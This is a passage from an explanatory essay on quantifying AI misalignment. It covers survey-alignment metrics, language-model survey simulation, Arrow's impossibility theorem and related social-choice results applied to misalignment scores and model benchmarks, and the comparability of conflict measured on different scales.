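N is the number of possible answers. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps along the answer scale needed to turn the model's distribution of answers into the public's. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) applies a version of this score to GPT-4.1, which scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans.

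Newer work often changes the distance. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses the older score as a supplement to the Hellinger distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for the latter:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P and Q are the two distributions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities.

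Other benchmarks test whether a model can predict people's answers, which is different from sharing their opinions. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets and compared each model with a uniform guess:

score = 100 × [1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, uniform)]

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For stability, the published calculation replaces the denominator with its average over the dataset. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means a match no better than assigning every answer the same probability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80, and ten models scored below 0.

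*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the gap between a model's answers and people's depends on the task the model is given. The researchers gave four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey and measured the gap between each answer and the responses of people in a given country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gap for GPT-5.4 was 0.343 when it gave its own answers and 0.270 when it predicted how a person from the country would answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap fell only from 0.312 to 0.293.

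An AI can also match the public's distribution of answers more closely while disagreeing with people more often. In the five-person example, an AI that always says yes scores 0.6 on the OpinionQA formula. An AI that says yes 60% of the time on each question scores a perfect 1 because its distribution matches the public's, but it would disagree with a randomly chosen person 48% of the time, compared with 40% for the AI that always says yes. A perfect match is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a poor guide to how often an AI's decisions will go against someone's wishes.

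Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, work row-first. They compare a model's most frequent answer to each question with each person's answer:

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

They average this over questions to get a score for each person, and then over people. Using responses from 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, they found overall scores from 0.581 to 0.745 for ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They could also use the individual scores to compare how well the models agree with different people. Richer and more educated respondents had higher scores on average, and country of residence alone explained 7.3% to 27.8% of the variation between people, depending on the model.

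Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, but it was one of two models that tended to choose the middle of the answer scale. If half the population is at each end of a five-point scale, an AI in the middle scores 0.6 with everyone, while an AI at one end scores 1 with half the people and 0.2 with the rest. Both average 0.6, so only their scores with each person show the difference.

### Which views go together in one person

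Column-first scores also ignore which answers come from the same person, because they use only the percentages for each question. In the five-person example, 60% say yes to each question. The percentages would be the same if three people said yes to everything and two said no to everything. An AI that always says yes would therefore get the same column-first score in both populations, even though it agrees on most issues with two of the five people in the original population and with three in the other.

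The problem also arises when researchers use language models to simulate the public. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) includes a simple baseline that draws each answer independently from the human percentages for that question. Of the baselines, it matches distributions best and correlations worst.

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, found the same gap in trained models. In one test, on a survey of teachers and countries that the models had not seen in training, a model trained on single questions had an average Jensen–Shannon error of 0.012 per question but 0.150 on people's combined answers to related questions. Huang and colleagues then trained a second model on complete questionnaires and reweighted the questionnaires it generated to match the first model's percentages. The error per question stayed at 0.012, while the error on combined answers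 fell to 0.013.

A model can match a group's answer percentages better and still match the correlations between questions worse. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small model imitate ten demographic groups. Training it on each group's Reddit posts generally matched the percentages better than instructing it to play a member of the group. The paper also scored how closely the correlations between questions followed the human pattern, with 1 as a perfect match. The trained versions scored 0.09 and the instructed ones 0.16, compared with 0.999 for two random halves of the human data. These correlations use group averages, so they show which views go together across groups, not within individuals.

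In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the demographic profiles of real respondents, including party and ideology. The simulated individuals' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's, which is the opposite error to that of independent draws. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest ratio. In tests on one survey, forcing the answer percentages for each question to match the human ones still left correlations at 1.54 and 2.43 times the human level.

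Making the models answer more randomly reduced the correlations, but the simulated people then contradicted themselves when asked the same question twice. Bang and colleagues had more success giving each simulated person stable traits, such as a level of interest in politics and views that departed from the party line on particular issues. The errors in the simulated answers were still larger than the differences between two human samples.

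Exaggerated correlations could hide Anscombe's paradox. If a simulation turned the five people into three who always say yes and two who always say no, an AI that sided with every majority would appear to agree with most people. Testing for the paradox therefore requires complete questionnaires from real people, or a simulation that researchers have checked against such questionnaires.

When only an average is available, the reasoning behind the three-fourths rule still limits how many people can have low individual scores. If average agreement is at least 0.75, no majority can have individual scores below 0.5. The highest average that Wightman and colleagues report for the questions all ten models answered is 0.745, just under that threshold. With the lowest, 0.581, as many as 84% of people could score 0.5 or less. The true share may be far smaller, and anyone with the individual scores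 can count it directly.

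## When Arrow's theorem applies to a score

An AI can side with the majority on every issue and still disagree with most people on most issues. When an analyst compares three or more situations, majority voting may also fail to rank them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that this problem extends to any reasonable method that receives only rankings. Whether his theorem limits a misalignment score therefore depends on the score's inputs.

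### A majority cycle over three situations

Suppose a regulator compares three shopping deployments, A, B and C, on three issues, using these issue scores.

| Issue | A | B | C | Order from less to more misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | A, B, C |
| Household goods | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | B, C, A |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | C, A, B |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.27 | C, A, B |

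If each issue has one vote, A beats B by two votes to one, because it has less conflict over groceries and privacy. B beats C on groceries and household goods. But C beats A on household goods and privacy, so the votes form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

With a cycle, the order of the votes decides the winner. If the regulator compares A with B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow later defended the requirement of a consistent ranking by arguing that it prevents this kind of dependence on order.

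### The theorem and its translation

Arrow's theorem concerns three or more alternatives and a fixed, finite group of at least two voters, each of whom ranks all the alternatives, with ties allowed. For misalignment, the alternatives are situations, and each "voter" is an input that orders them from less to more misaligned. No rule for combining the orderings meets all five of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule accepts every possible combination of orderings.
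- *Ordering*: the result is always a complete ranking of the situations, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- *Unanimity*: if every input puts A strictly ahead of B, so does the overall ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall comparison of A and B depends only on how each input compares A and B.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single input gets its way on every pair it has a view about, whatever the other inputs are.

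Ordering situations by the conflict each agent faces works only if the same agents appear in every situation, so it is unsuitable for comparing deployments with different users. It also requires at least three agents, because conflict is symmetric in the pairwise model and, with equal weights, two agents always face the same amount and give the same ordering. With three or more agents, suitable conflict values near 0.5 can produce any combination of orderings.

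Issues can also be the inputs, as in the regulator's table. The conflict values on one issue don't limit those on another, so every combination of orderings is possible here too. But non-dictatorship is less compelling for issues than for people. A regulator might choose to rank driving systems by conflict over pedestrian collisions and use the other issues only to break ties. This rule meets the other four conditions, and many people would find it defensible.

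A finer division has one input for each agent on each issue, so 100 agents and eight issues give 800 orderings. A dictator would then be one agent's position on one issue, which is much harder to defend.

### Why only a dictatorship remains

D'Antoni (2024) proves the theorem in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* by finding a cycle for every rule that is not a dictatorship. The sketch below adapts that proof to issues and assumes no ties. "Beats" means "comes out as less misaligned than".

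1. *Define winning sets.* By independence, the verdict on A and B depends only on which issues favor A. A set of issues wins for A over B if A beats B whenever exactly those issues favor A.
2. *Show that the names of the situations don't matter.* Suppose a set wins for A over B. Let its issues order the situations A, B, C, and let all other issues order them B, C, A. A beats B because the set wins, and B beats C by unanimity, so A must beat C. Only the issues in the set favor A over C, so the set also wins for A over C. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.
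3. *Find a single issue that wins alone.* All the issues together form a winning set, by unanimity. Take a winning set with as few issues as possible, suppose it has at least two, and split it into parts P and Q. Let P order the situations A, B, C, let Q order them C, A, B, and let any remaining issues order them B, C, A. A beats B because P and Q together win. Only Q favors C over B, and Q is too small to win, so B beats C. Only P favors A over C, and P is too small to win, so C beats A. This is a cycle, so the smallest winning set must have only one issue.
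4. *Show that this issue is a dictator.* Suppose the issue is privacy, and some set without privacy also wins. Let privacy order the situations C, A, B, let the issues in the other set order them B, C, A, and let any remaining issues order them C, B, A. A beats B because privacy wins alone, B beats C because the other set wins, and C beats A by unanimity. This is another cycle. No set without privacy can win, so privacy decides every comparison.

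The cycle in step 3 is the regulator's cycle again, with three blocs of issues in place of three single issues.

The conditions exclude almost every possible rule. For three issues and three situations, there are more than 10^168 ways to assign a ranking to each combination of orderings. D'Antoni shows that only eight of these rules remain after the argument up to step 2. Three are dictatorships and one is majority voting. Another follows the minority unless the issues are unanimous, and the last three reverse the ordering of one chosen issue unless all the issues agree. The five non-dictatorial rules each produce a cycle for some combination of orderings.

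In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) allows ties and finds the dictator in another way. He starts with situation B in last place on every issue, then moves it to first place on one issue at a time. Arrow's conditions imply that B jumps from last to first in the overall ranking at a single step. The issue that changed at that step is the dictator.

In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove that any rule meeting Arrow's conditions other than ordering produces, for some combination of inputs, a cycle through all the alternatives. A regulator comparing ten deployments could therefore face a cycle containing all ten, with none in first or last place, whereas a smaller cycle might still leave one deployment that beats all the others.

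Giving some issues more weight does not prevent cycles unless one issue outweighs all the others combined. In the example of the car and the pedestrian, pedestrian collisions have about 41% of the total weight. Suppose pedestrian collisions order three situations A, B, C, vehicle collisions order them C, A, B, and the six lesser issues order them B, C, A. Adding up the weights on each side again gives a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. An issue with more than half of the total weight would prevent this, but it would be a dictator in Arrow's sense.

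### What the theorem leaves open for scores

Arrow's theorem allows misalignment scores. A score gives each situation a number, and numbers cannot form a cycle, so every score meets the ordering condition. In the regulator's table, the average puts C first, then A, then B.

The average can do this because it uses more than the orderings. If A scored 0.45 on household goods instead of 0.6, each issue would still order the deployments the same way, but A's average would drop from 0.30 to 0.25, and A would overtake C. A rule that received only the orderings could not respond to this change. Arrow's theorem therefore does not apply to the pairwise-conflict score, provided that a given amount of conflict means the same thing on every issue.

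Scores built from orderings alone are within its scope. They are always transitive, so they must break another condition, and in practice it is usually independence. A common example is the average rank, which orders situations in the same way as the Borda count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four candidates that also works for deployments:

| | Groceries | Household goods | Privacy | A's average rank | B's average rank |
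|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| After | A, C, D, B | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D | 1.67 | 2.00 |

Between the two rows, C and D reduce their conflict over groceries and overtake B. A then moves ahead of B overall, although nothing has changed at A or B. A company that runs A, C and D could use this effect to make A look better than a competitor's deployment.

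Analysts sometimes have to work with orderings. Human judges may be able to say which of two deployments is worse but not by how much, and an analyst may have no agreed way to convert privacy complaints into the same units as wasted money.

### When only one table of data exists

The independence condition restricts how verdicts can differ between tables of data, so it rules nothing out if only one table can ever exist. The economist Paul Samuelson argued similarly that Arrow's theorem does not limit judgments based on a single set of preferences.

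Whether this argument helps with misalignment depends on what the alternatives are. A regulator who fixes a formula before measuring three deployments does not know what the data will be, so the formula has to work for many possible tables. Arrow gave a similar reason for considering many sets of preferences. If the alternatives are instead fully described situations, each already includes its conflicts, so each issue can order three given situations in only one way. The philosopher Susan Hurley made a related point about moral values, whose ranking of the same options cannot change the way a person's can.

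In 1976, Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, published impossibility theorems for a single table. They replaced independence with *single-profile neutrality*, which requires that if every issue ranks A against B the same way it ranks C against D, the overall ranking must too.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Household goods | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
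| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

B ranks above C on both issues, so unanimity puts B above C overall. A ranks above both B and C on groceries and below both on household goods, so neutrality requires A to beat both, lose to both or tie with both overall. A cannot tie with both, because B and C would then also be tied. A must therefore come first or last, which means the overall ranking follows the same issue when comparing A with B as when comparing A with C.

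The average violates neutrality by putting A between B and C. This placement is reasonable because on household goods A is worse than B by 0.30 but worse than C by only 0.05. Neutrality requires the analyst to ignore the difference between those two gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the condition is easy to reject because it excludes ethically relevant information. "Dictator" is also misleading when there is only one table. As the economist Aanund Hylland pointed out, a person whose preferences match the outcome of a single decision may just have been on the winning side.

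### Allowing inconsistent ties

Another response to Arrow's theorem is to require less than a full ranking. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's other conditions can all hold together if only strict comparisons have to be transitive. A could then tie with both B and C even though B beats C.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that all the rules this allows are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, there is a fixed group of inputs such that if they all rank A above B, the aggregate ranking does too, and if any one of them ranks A above B, the aggregate ranking can't place B above A. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member.

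If every issue belongs to the oligarchy, one deployment beats another only when it does better on all of them, and otherwise the two tie. In the table with two issues, B beats C and A ties with both. The rule becomes less decisive as issues are added. If the orderings on eight issues were independent and random, all eight would rank a given pair the same way only once in 128 cases.

A regulator could limit the oligarchy to a few critical issues, such as pedestrian collisions and privacy. That might suit a safety rule, since no deployment could rank above another while being worse on a critical issue. But no single score can express the resulting ranking, because it can tie A with both B and C yet place B above C. If A had the same score as B and C, then B and C would also be tied.

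### Measuring conflict and choosing for a group

Arrow asked how a group can combine its members' rankings into one ranking to make choices. A misalignment score measures how much the members conflict, and a group can have little conflict but great difficulty choosing. Suppose three people rank ten policies for an AI and agree on everything except the order of the top three, where their rankings form a majority cycle. Any two of them disagree on only 2 of the 45 pairs of policies, so their average conflict is 0.04, but no policy beats all the others by majority vote. By contrast, a large population that divides evenly between two policies has an average conflict of about 0.5. Because there are only two alternatives, there can be no cycle and Arrow's theorem does not apply.

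The purpose also affects which inputs make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice notes that using only orderings may be easier to justify in a voting method than in a method for evaluating states of society. A voting system is limited to what ballots record, but an analyst who has measured the amount of conflict on each issue has little reason to discard that information.

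Most work that applies Arrow's theorem and related results to AI concerns choice. Peter Eckersley argued in 2019 that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not have a single, fully specified objective function. He relied mainly on impossibility theorems from population ethics and suggested objectives that leave some comparisons uncertain or undecided. Abhilash Mishra applied voting theory to reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023. He argued, according to the summary in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025), that no voting rule can combine diverse preferences fairly and consistently without violating essential principles, such as respect for individual rights.

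Vincent Conitzer and colleagues took a more constructive view in a 2024 paper, *Social choice should guide AI alignment in dealing with diverse human feedback*, treating social choice as a source of methods for deciding whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. This view is compatible with the impossibility theorems, since developers still need a method even if none has every desirable property.

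*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) has results that support each side. It models alignment training as a decision based on a random sample, in which each item records one person's ranking of the possible outcomes on one issue. When issues have three or more outcomes and the AI may adopt any combination of rankings, no method satisfies probabilistic versions of unanimity and independence together with a convergence requirement. But if every issue is a yes-or-no question, majority voting comes close to the highest achievable average agreement, given a large enough sample. The more complex the set of policies the AI can adopt, the larger the sample must be. The theorems do not transfer directly to a misalignment score, because each item in the sample ranks the outcomes of one issue instead of whole situations.

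### Cycles and reversals in model benchmarks

Benchmarks that combine several metrics provide measured evidence on how often these problems occur. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied HELM MMLU, which records the accuracy, speed and output length of 23 language models on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The metrics take the place of issues, and the models take the place of situations. On formal logic, three models form a cycle:

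| Metric | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 | GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 |
| Time in seconds | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.41 | Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Length in bytes | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.00 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 |

Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three metrics and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Because they searched many combinations of models and metrics, they would have found even rare cycles, so the figure does not show how often a typical comparison fails. In a separate analysis of 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. Consistent rankings were less common in larger comparisons. With nine models and three metrics, majority voting gave one in 80% of cases, compared with an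 expected 14% for random rankings.

Ranking models by their average rank avoids cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. On world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

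### Restricting the inputs

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to accept every combination of orderings. If some combinations never occur, majority voting may meet all the other conditions. The best-known restriction is single-peakedness, which here means that the situations lie on a line and conflict rises in both directions from each input's best point. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never cycles under this restriction if the number of inputs is odd.

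In the regulator's cycle, each of the three deployments is the worst on one issue. This cannot happen with single-peaked inputs, because the middle one of any three situations is never the worst. Sen later showed that a weaker condition is enough to rule out cycles when the number of inputs is odd and there are no ties: among any three situations, there must be one that no input ranks first, one that no input ranks second, or one that no input ranks last.

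Ties can still cause problems when the number of inputs is even. If one issue ranks three situations C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A, then C beats A, but B ties with both. An analyst can solve this by adding one fixed, artificial input that is single-peaked along the same line.

Gordienko and colleagues tested for this structure in their 3,486 combinations of model sets and metric sets. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 combinations, or 41%. When the metrics were four slightly different ways of scoring accuracy, or any three of them, 99% of combinations passed. When at least one metric was time or length, only 33% did. The overall share fell to about 30% when ties were broken at random instead of alphabetically.

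Misalignment data would probably have this structure in some cases. Suppose three versions of an assistant differ only in how cautious they are, and each user has an ideal level of caution. If a user's conflict with the assistant grows with the distance from that ideal, the users' orderings are single-peaked. Orderings by issue need not be, even for the same three versions:

| Issue | Caution levels from least to most conflict |
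|---|---|
| Privacy | High, medium, low |
| Usefulness | Medium, low, high |
| Predictability | Low, high, medium |

Predictability breaks the pattern because an assistant that refuses some requests is harder to predict than one that refuses nearly all or almost none. The result is a cycle in which medium caution beats low, low beats high, and high beats medium. There is even less reason to expect a single line when deployments differ in many ways at once. The benchmark results suggest that orderings are most regular when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, but a regulator most needs an overall verdict when the issues favor different deployments.

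Some evidence suggests that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to single-peaked, because participants come to see a question along the same dimension. This might help when the inputs are people's preferences, but it would not change how deployments rank on issues such as privacy and usefulness.

Restrictions of this kind guarantee a consistent ranking, but one can exist without them. Gordienko and colleagues also examined OpenML, a benchmark that compares seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and test time. None of its 80 datasets had single-peaked rankings, but majority voting still gave a complete and consistent ranking on 40, and 61 had a classifier that beat all the others. They recommend checking for such a winner when the full ranking fails. If there isn't one, the analyst can report the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. A regulator could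 do the same with deployments and then choose within the group by the issue that matters most.

### How badly a rule violates an axiom

Sana and colleagues replace the pass-or-fail verdicts on independence and unanimity with two scores between 0 and 1, which they compute for a particular set of ballots. For independence, they remove each candidate in turn, apply the voting rule again, and count how many pairs of the remaining candidates change order:

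independence score = 1 − (reversed pairs) / [m × (m − 1) × (m − 2) / 2]

Here m is the number of candidates, and the denominator is the largest possible number of reversals. They base the unanimity score on the pair of candidates for which the fewest voters agree with the final ranking. If M is the share who agree with the ranking on that pair, the score is M/(1 − M) when M is below one half, and 1 otherwise. It is 0 when the rule overrides a unanimous preference and 1 when the ranking respects every majority.

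Arrow's theorem then becomes the statement that a rule is a dictatorship if and only if, for every possible set of ballots, its independence score is 1 and its unanimity score is above 0.

Sana and colleagues computed both scores for five voting rules on ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections. The Borda count most often had the highest scores, although it violates independence in principle. In one Renfrewshire ward in 2022, it scored 0.93 for independence and 1.00 for unanimity. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, scored 0.80 and 0.44. Its low unanimity score means that only about 31% of voters agreed with how it ranked one pair of candidates.

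An analyst could test a ranking of deployments in the same way, by removing each deployment and recording what changes. A high stability score would be reassuring if nobody had tried to influence the comparison. It would be less reassuring in a regulated market, because a developer who knows the rule can search for the rare cases where adding or improving one deployment moves another up the ranking. Stability is also not always desirable. Sana and colleagues point out that political representation may call for other properties, such as giving sizable minorities a share of the seats, and a rule that closely follows majorities can fail to do this.

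## Comparing conflict on different scales

Suppose a regulator compares two shopping deployments by adding the hours and money each wastes. X wastes 2 hours and $600, and Y wastes 5 hours and $400. If money is measured in hundreds of dollars, the sums are 2 + 6 = 8 for X and 5 + 4 = 9 for Y, so X looks less misaligned. If it is measured in units of $50, the sums are 2 + 12 = 14 and 5 + 8 = 13, so Y looks less misaligned, although neither deployment has changed. Multiplying the two figures avoids this reversal. The products for X and Y are 12 and 20 in the first units and 24 and 40 in the second, so X has the lower product both times.

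Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, finds the same reversal in Dutch pollution data. Between 1980 and 1985, sulfur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average of the two figures fell from 258 to 255. But a kiloton of phosphorus does about as much damage as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so an analyst could equally well report the phosphorus as the equivalent of 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen. The average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650.

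A misalignment score can avoid Arrow's impossibility result by using amounts of conflict instead of rankings, but only if those amounts are comparable. How they can be compared determines which formulas an analyst can use.

### Rankings that survive rescaling

In 1970, Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework from rankings to numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The analyst first decides which changes in the numbers carry no information, such as a switch from dollars to half-dollars. A permissible rule must rank situations the same way before and after every such change.

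The inputs can be figures for the conflict each agent faces or scores for each issue. Every row of the table assumes that the rule respects unanimity and compares two situations using only the figures for those two.

| What is comparable | Changes that carry no information | Permissible rules | Other axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences within each input | A separate factor and shift for each input | Dictatorship | Continuity |
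| Levels across inputs | One increasing transformation for all inputs | The highest conflict (worst-off rule) | Continuity, anonymity, equity |
| Differences across inputs | One factor for all, a separate shift for each | Weighted sums | Continuity |
| Levels and differences across inputs | One factor and one shift for all | The average plus a term for inequality | Continuity |
| Ratios within each input | A separate factor for each, no shifts | Weighted products | Continuity, strict monotonicity, positive numbers only |
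| Ratios within and across inputs | One factor for all, no shifts | Weighted power means | Continuity, strict monotonicity, separability, positive numbers only |

Continuity means that tiny changes in the figures cannot reverse a clear verdict. Separability means that inputs with the same figure in both situations do not affect the comparison. The first four rows follow *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which restates older welfare theorems in terms of costs. The last two come from *Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004). To apply any of these results to misalignment, an analyst has to treat conflict as a cost and compare situations with the same agents or issues.

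The first row may seem surprising because the rule receives numbers but is still a dictatorship. Suppose an input gives situation A 0.3 and situation B 0.4. Multiplying by 5 and subtracting 1.4 turns them into 0.1 and 0.6. Since each input can have its own factor and shift, any two figures can be turned into any other two in the same order, so the size of the gap carries no information. The gap could be measured against a third situation, but independence of irrelevant alternatives rules that out. Only the rankings are left, so Arrow's theorem applies. The argument also works if all figures must stay between 0 and 1.

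If differences are comparable across inputs, a rule can depend on how much each input gains or loses between two situations. To be consistent over a chain of comparisons, the rule has to give each input's gains a fixed weight, which makes it a weighted sum. The same argument applies to the logarithms of the inputs, because multiplying an input by a factor adds a constant to its logarithm. The result is a weighted sum of logarithms, which gives the same ranking as a weighted product.

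If levels of conflict are comparable across agents, an analyst can tell who faces the most conflict but not by how much. The permissible rules then use the level at one rank, such as the highest or the median. Only the highest satisfies the equity axiom, which says that a transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one never makes things worse if their order stays the same. A weaker kind of comparison also avoids dictatorship. If a conflict of 0 means the same for everyone, an analyst can count the agents above it, as simple poverty measures count the people below a poverty line.

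Hall and colleagues illustrate the framework with solar producers whose output a grid operator has to limit. If losing a kilowatt-hour is equally bad for every producer, the operator can minimize the total loss. If the operator can tell only who is worse off, it can minimize the largest loss. If it cannot compare producers at all, it can maximize the product of their permitted outputs, where each output is the producer's gain relative to a complete shutdown. The same problem has three defensible solutions, and Hall and colleagues recommend publishing the comparability assumption alongside the result.

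Similar results exist for training AI systems. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) shows that reward functions must rank outcomes by total utility if they satisfy anonymity and the axioms in the row on comparable differences. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which concerns training one model on feedback from several parties, compares a family of rules that includes sums and products. Only the product is unaffected when one party's utilities are multiplied by a constant, and only the sum is unaffected when a constant is added to them.

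The pairwise-conflict score is an average of weighted conflicts, so it is a weighted sum and needs comparable differences. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, prove that when only differences are comparable, only ratios of differences between scores are meaningful. An analyst can then say that moving from A to B helps twice as much as moving from A to C, but not that B has half the misalignment of C, because adding a constant to both scores would change that ratio. An analyst who trusts that a conflict value of 0 means no conflict can make both claims.

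Nebel argues in *Utils and Shmutils* that theorems of this kind rest on a mistake, because rules should apply to quantities with units, such as 2 utils (units of well-being), and not to bare numbers such as 2. In the opening example, a regulator who halves the unit of money can also halve the weight on it, and the sums return to 8 and 9. The objection is persuasive when the analyst knows the correct exchange rate in some unit, because converting that rate is simple arithmetic. But it does not provide the rate, so a regulator with no reason to treat an hour as equal to $100 rather than $50 still cannot tell which deployment is better.

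### Products and issues without conflict

Ebert and Welsch call an environmental index meaningful if no permissible change of units can reverse its rankings. Pollutant loads are positive amounts that analysts can record in pounds, kilograms or tons, and there is no natural rate for converting one pollutant into another, so the geometric mean is meaningful for them but the ordinary average is not. For the Dutch data, the geometric mean falls both in the original units, from 253.5 to 249.0, and after the conversion to nitrogen, from 801.6 to 787.4.

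Copying this solution for misalignment would be a mistake, because a geometric mean is 0 whenever any one score is 0. In the shopping example, the geometric mean of the two issue scores is about 0.20. If the small conflict over groceries disappeared, it would fall to 0, the score for perfect alignment, even if the dispute over household goods remained as bad as before. A developer could therefore get a perfect score by adding one issue on which everybody agrees. The score would also violate strict monotonicity, because conflict on the other issues could then rise without changing it. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring positive numbers, but many conflict values are 0.

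Adding a small constant to every issue score prevents zeros, but the choice of constant can change which deployment ranks as less misaligned. Suppose deployment P has issue scores of 0 and 0.9, and deployment Q has 0.05 and 0.3. With a constant of 0.01, the products are 0.009 for P and 0.019 for Q, so P ranks as less misaligned. With a constant of 0.1, they are 0.10 and 0.06, so Q does.

Products also give too little weight to severe conflict. Welsch regards the geometric mean as the more prudent choice because an ordinary average lets a finite improvement in one variable make up for any deterioration in another. That reasoning suits amounts of something good, which become very valuable when scarce, but the effect is the opposite for amounts of conflict. Two issues at 0.2 have the same product, 0.04, as one issue in total conflict (a score of 1) and another at 0.04, even though the sum is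 0.4 in the first case and 1.04 in the second.

A better version multiplies improvements over a bad benchmark, as in the solar example. If the benchmark is total conflict, each issue contributes 1 minus its conflict score, and higher products are better. Conflict scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, while two scores of 0.4 give 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. This rule ranks the second situation as better, whereas multiplying the conflict scores would rank the first as better. According to Hall and colleagues, an analyst who relaxes independence to allow one fixed benchmark can use this kind of rule without any comparison between inputs.

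The benchmark then affects the result. If it is an existing system with issue scores of 0.45 and 1, the improvements multiply to 0.035 for the first situation and 0.03 for the second, so the order reverses. The product can also still be zero, so a deployment that leaves one issue in total conflict and resolves 99 others scores no better than one that resolves nothing. This might suit a safety rule, but it is too extreme for a general measure of misalignment.

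Combining different kinds of scale is harder still. Temperature has an arbitrary zero but pollutant loads do not, and Welsch reports that a water quality index combining the two is meaningful only if it ignores one of them. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss concepts such as democracy that depend on several dimensions, including voter turnout and an independent judiciary. Misalignment could present the same difficulty if one issue were measured by a satisfaction rating and another by an amount of money.

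Measurements on different scales can be added together if the conversion rate between them is known. Scientists can add amounts of phosphorus and nitrogen because they know how damaging each is relative to the other, and they can add greenhouse gases by converting each to its warming effect. For misalignment, it may be possible to put a reasonable price on refunds and lost working time, but it is much harder to find a conversion rate between lost privacy and a late-night purchase that someone feels guilty about.

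### When 0.8 means the same for two agents

If conflict values are probabilities, they are on a common scale, because a 50% chance of incompatibility means the same thing for any pair of goals. They do not measure how much incompatibility harms each agent, which the pairwise-conflict score leaves to the weights. Kierans and colleagues give every agent the same range of weights, but this does not establish that the maximum weight represents the same harm for each agent. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) similarly notes that reporting utilities on a bounded scale does not make them comparable.

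The problem does not always affect rankings. Issue scores use a geometric mean, so with only two agents, doubling all of one agent's weights multiplies every issue score by √2 and leaves the order of situations unchanged. In the driving example, the estimated weights for the pedestrian could therefore all be double what they should be without affecting which of two maneuvers looks better. The error could still affect whether a maneuver exceeds a legal maximum, since halving the weights lowers the score for total conflict from 0.21 to 0.15.

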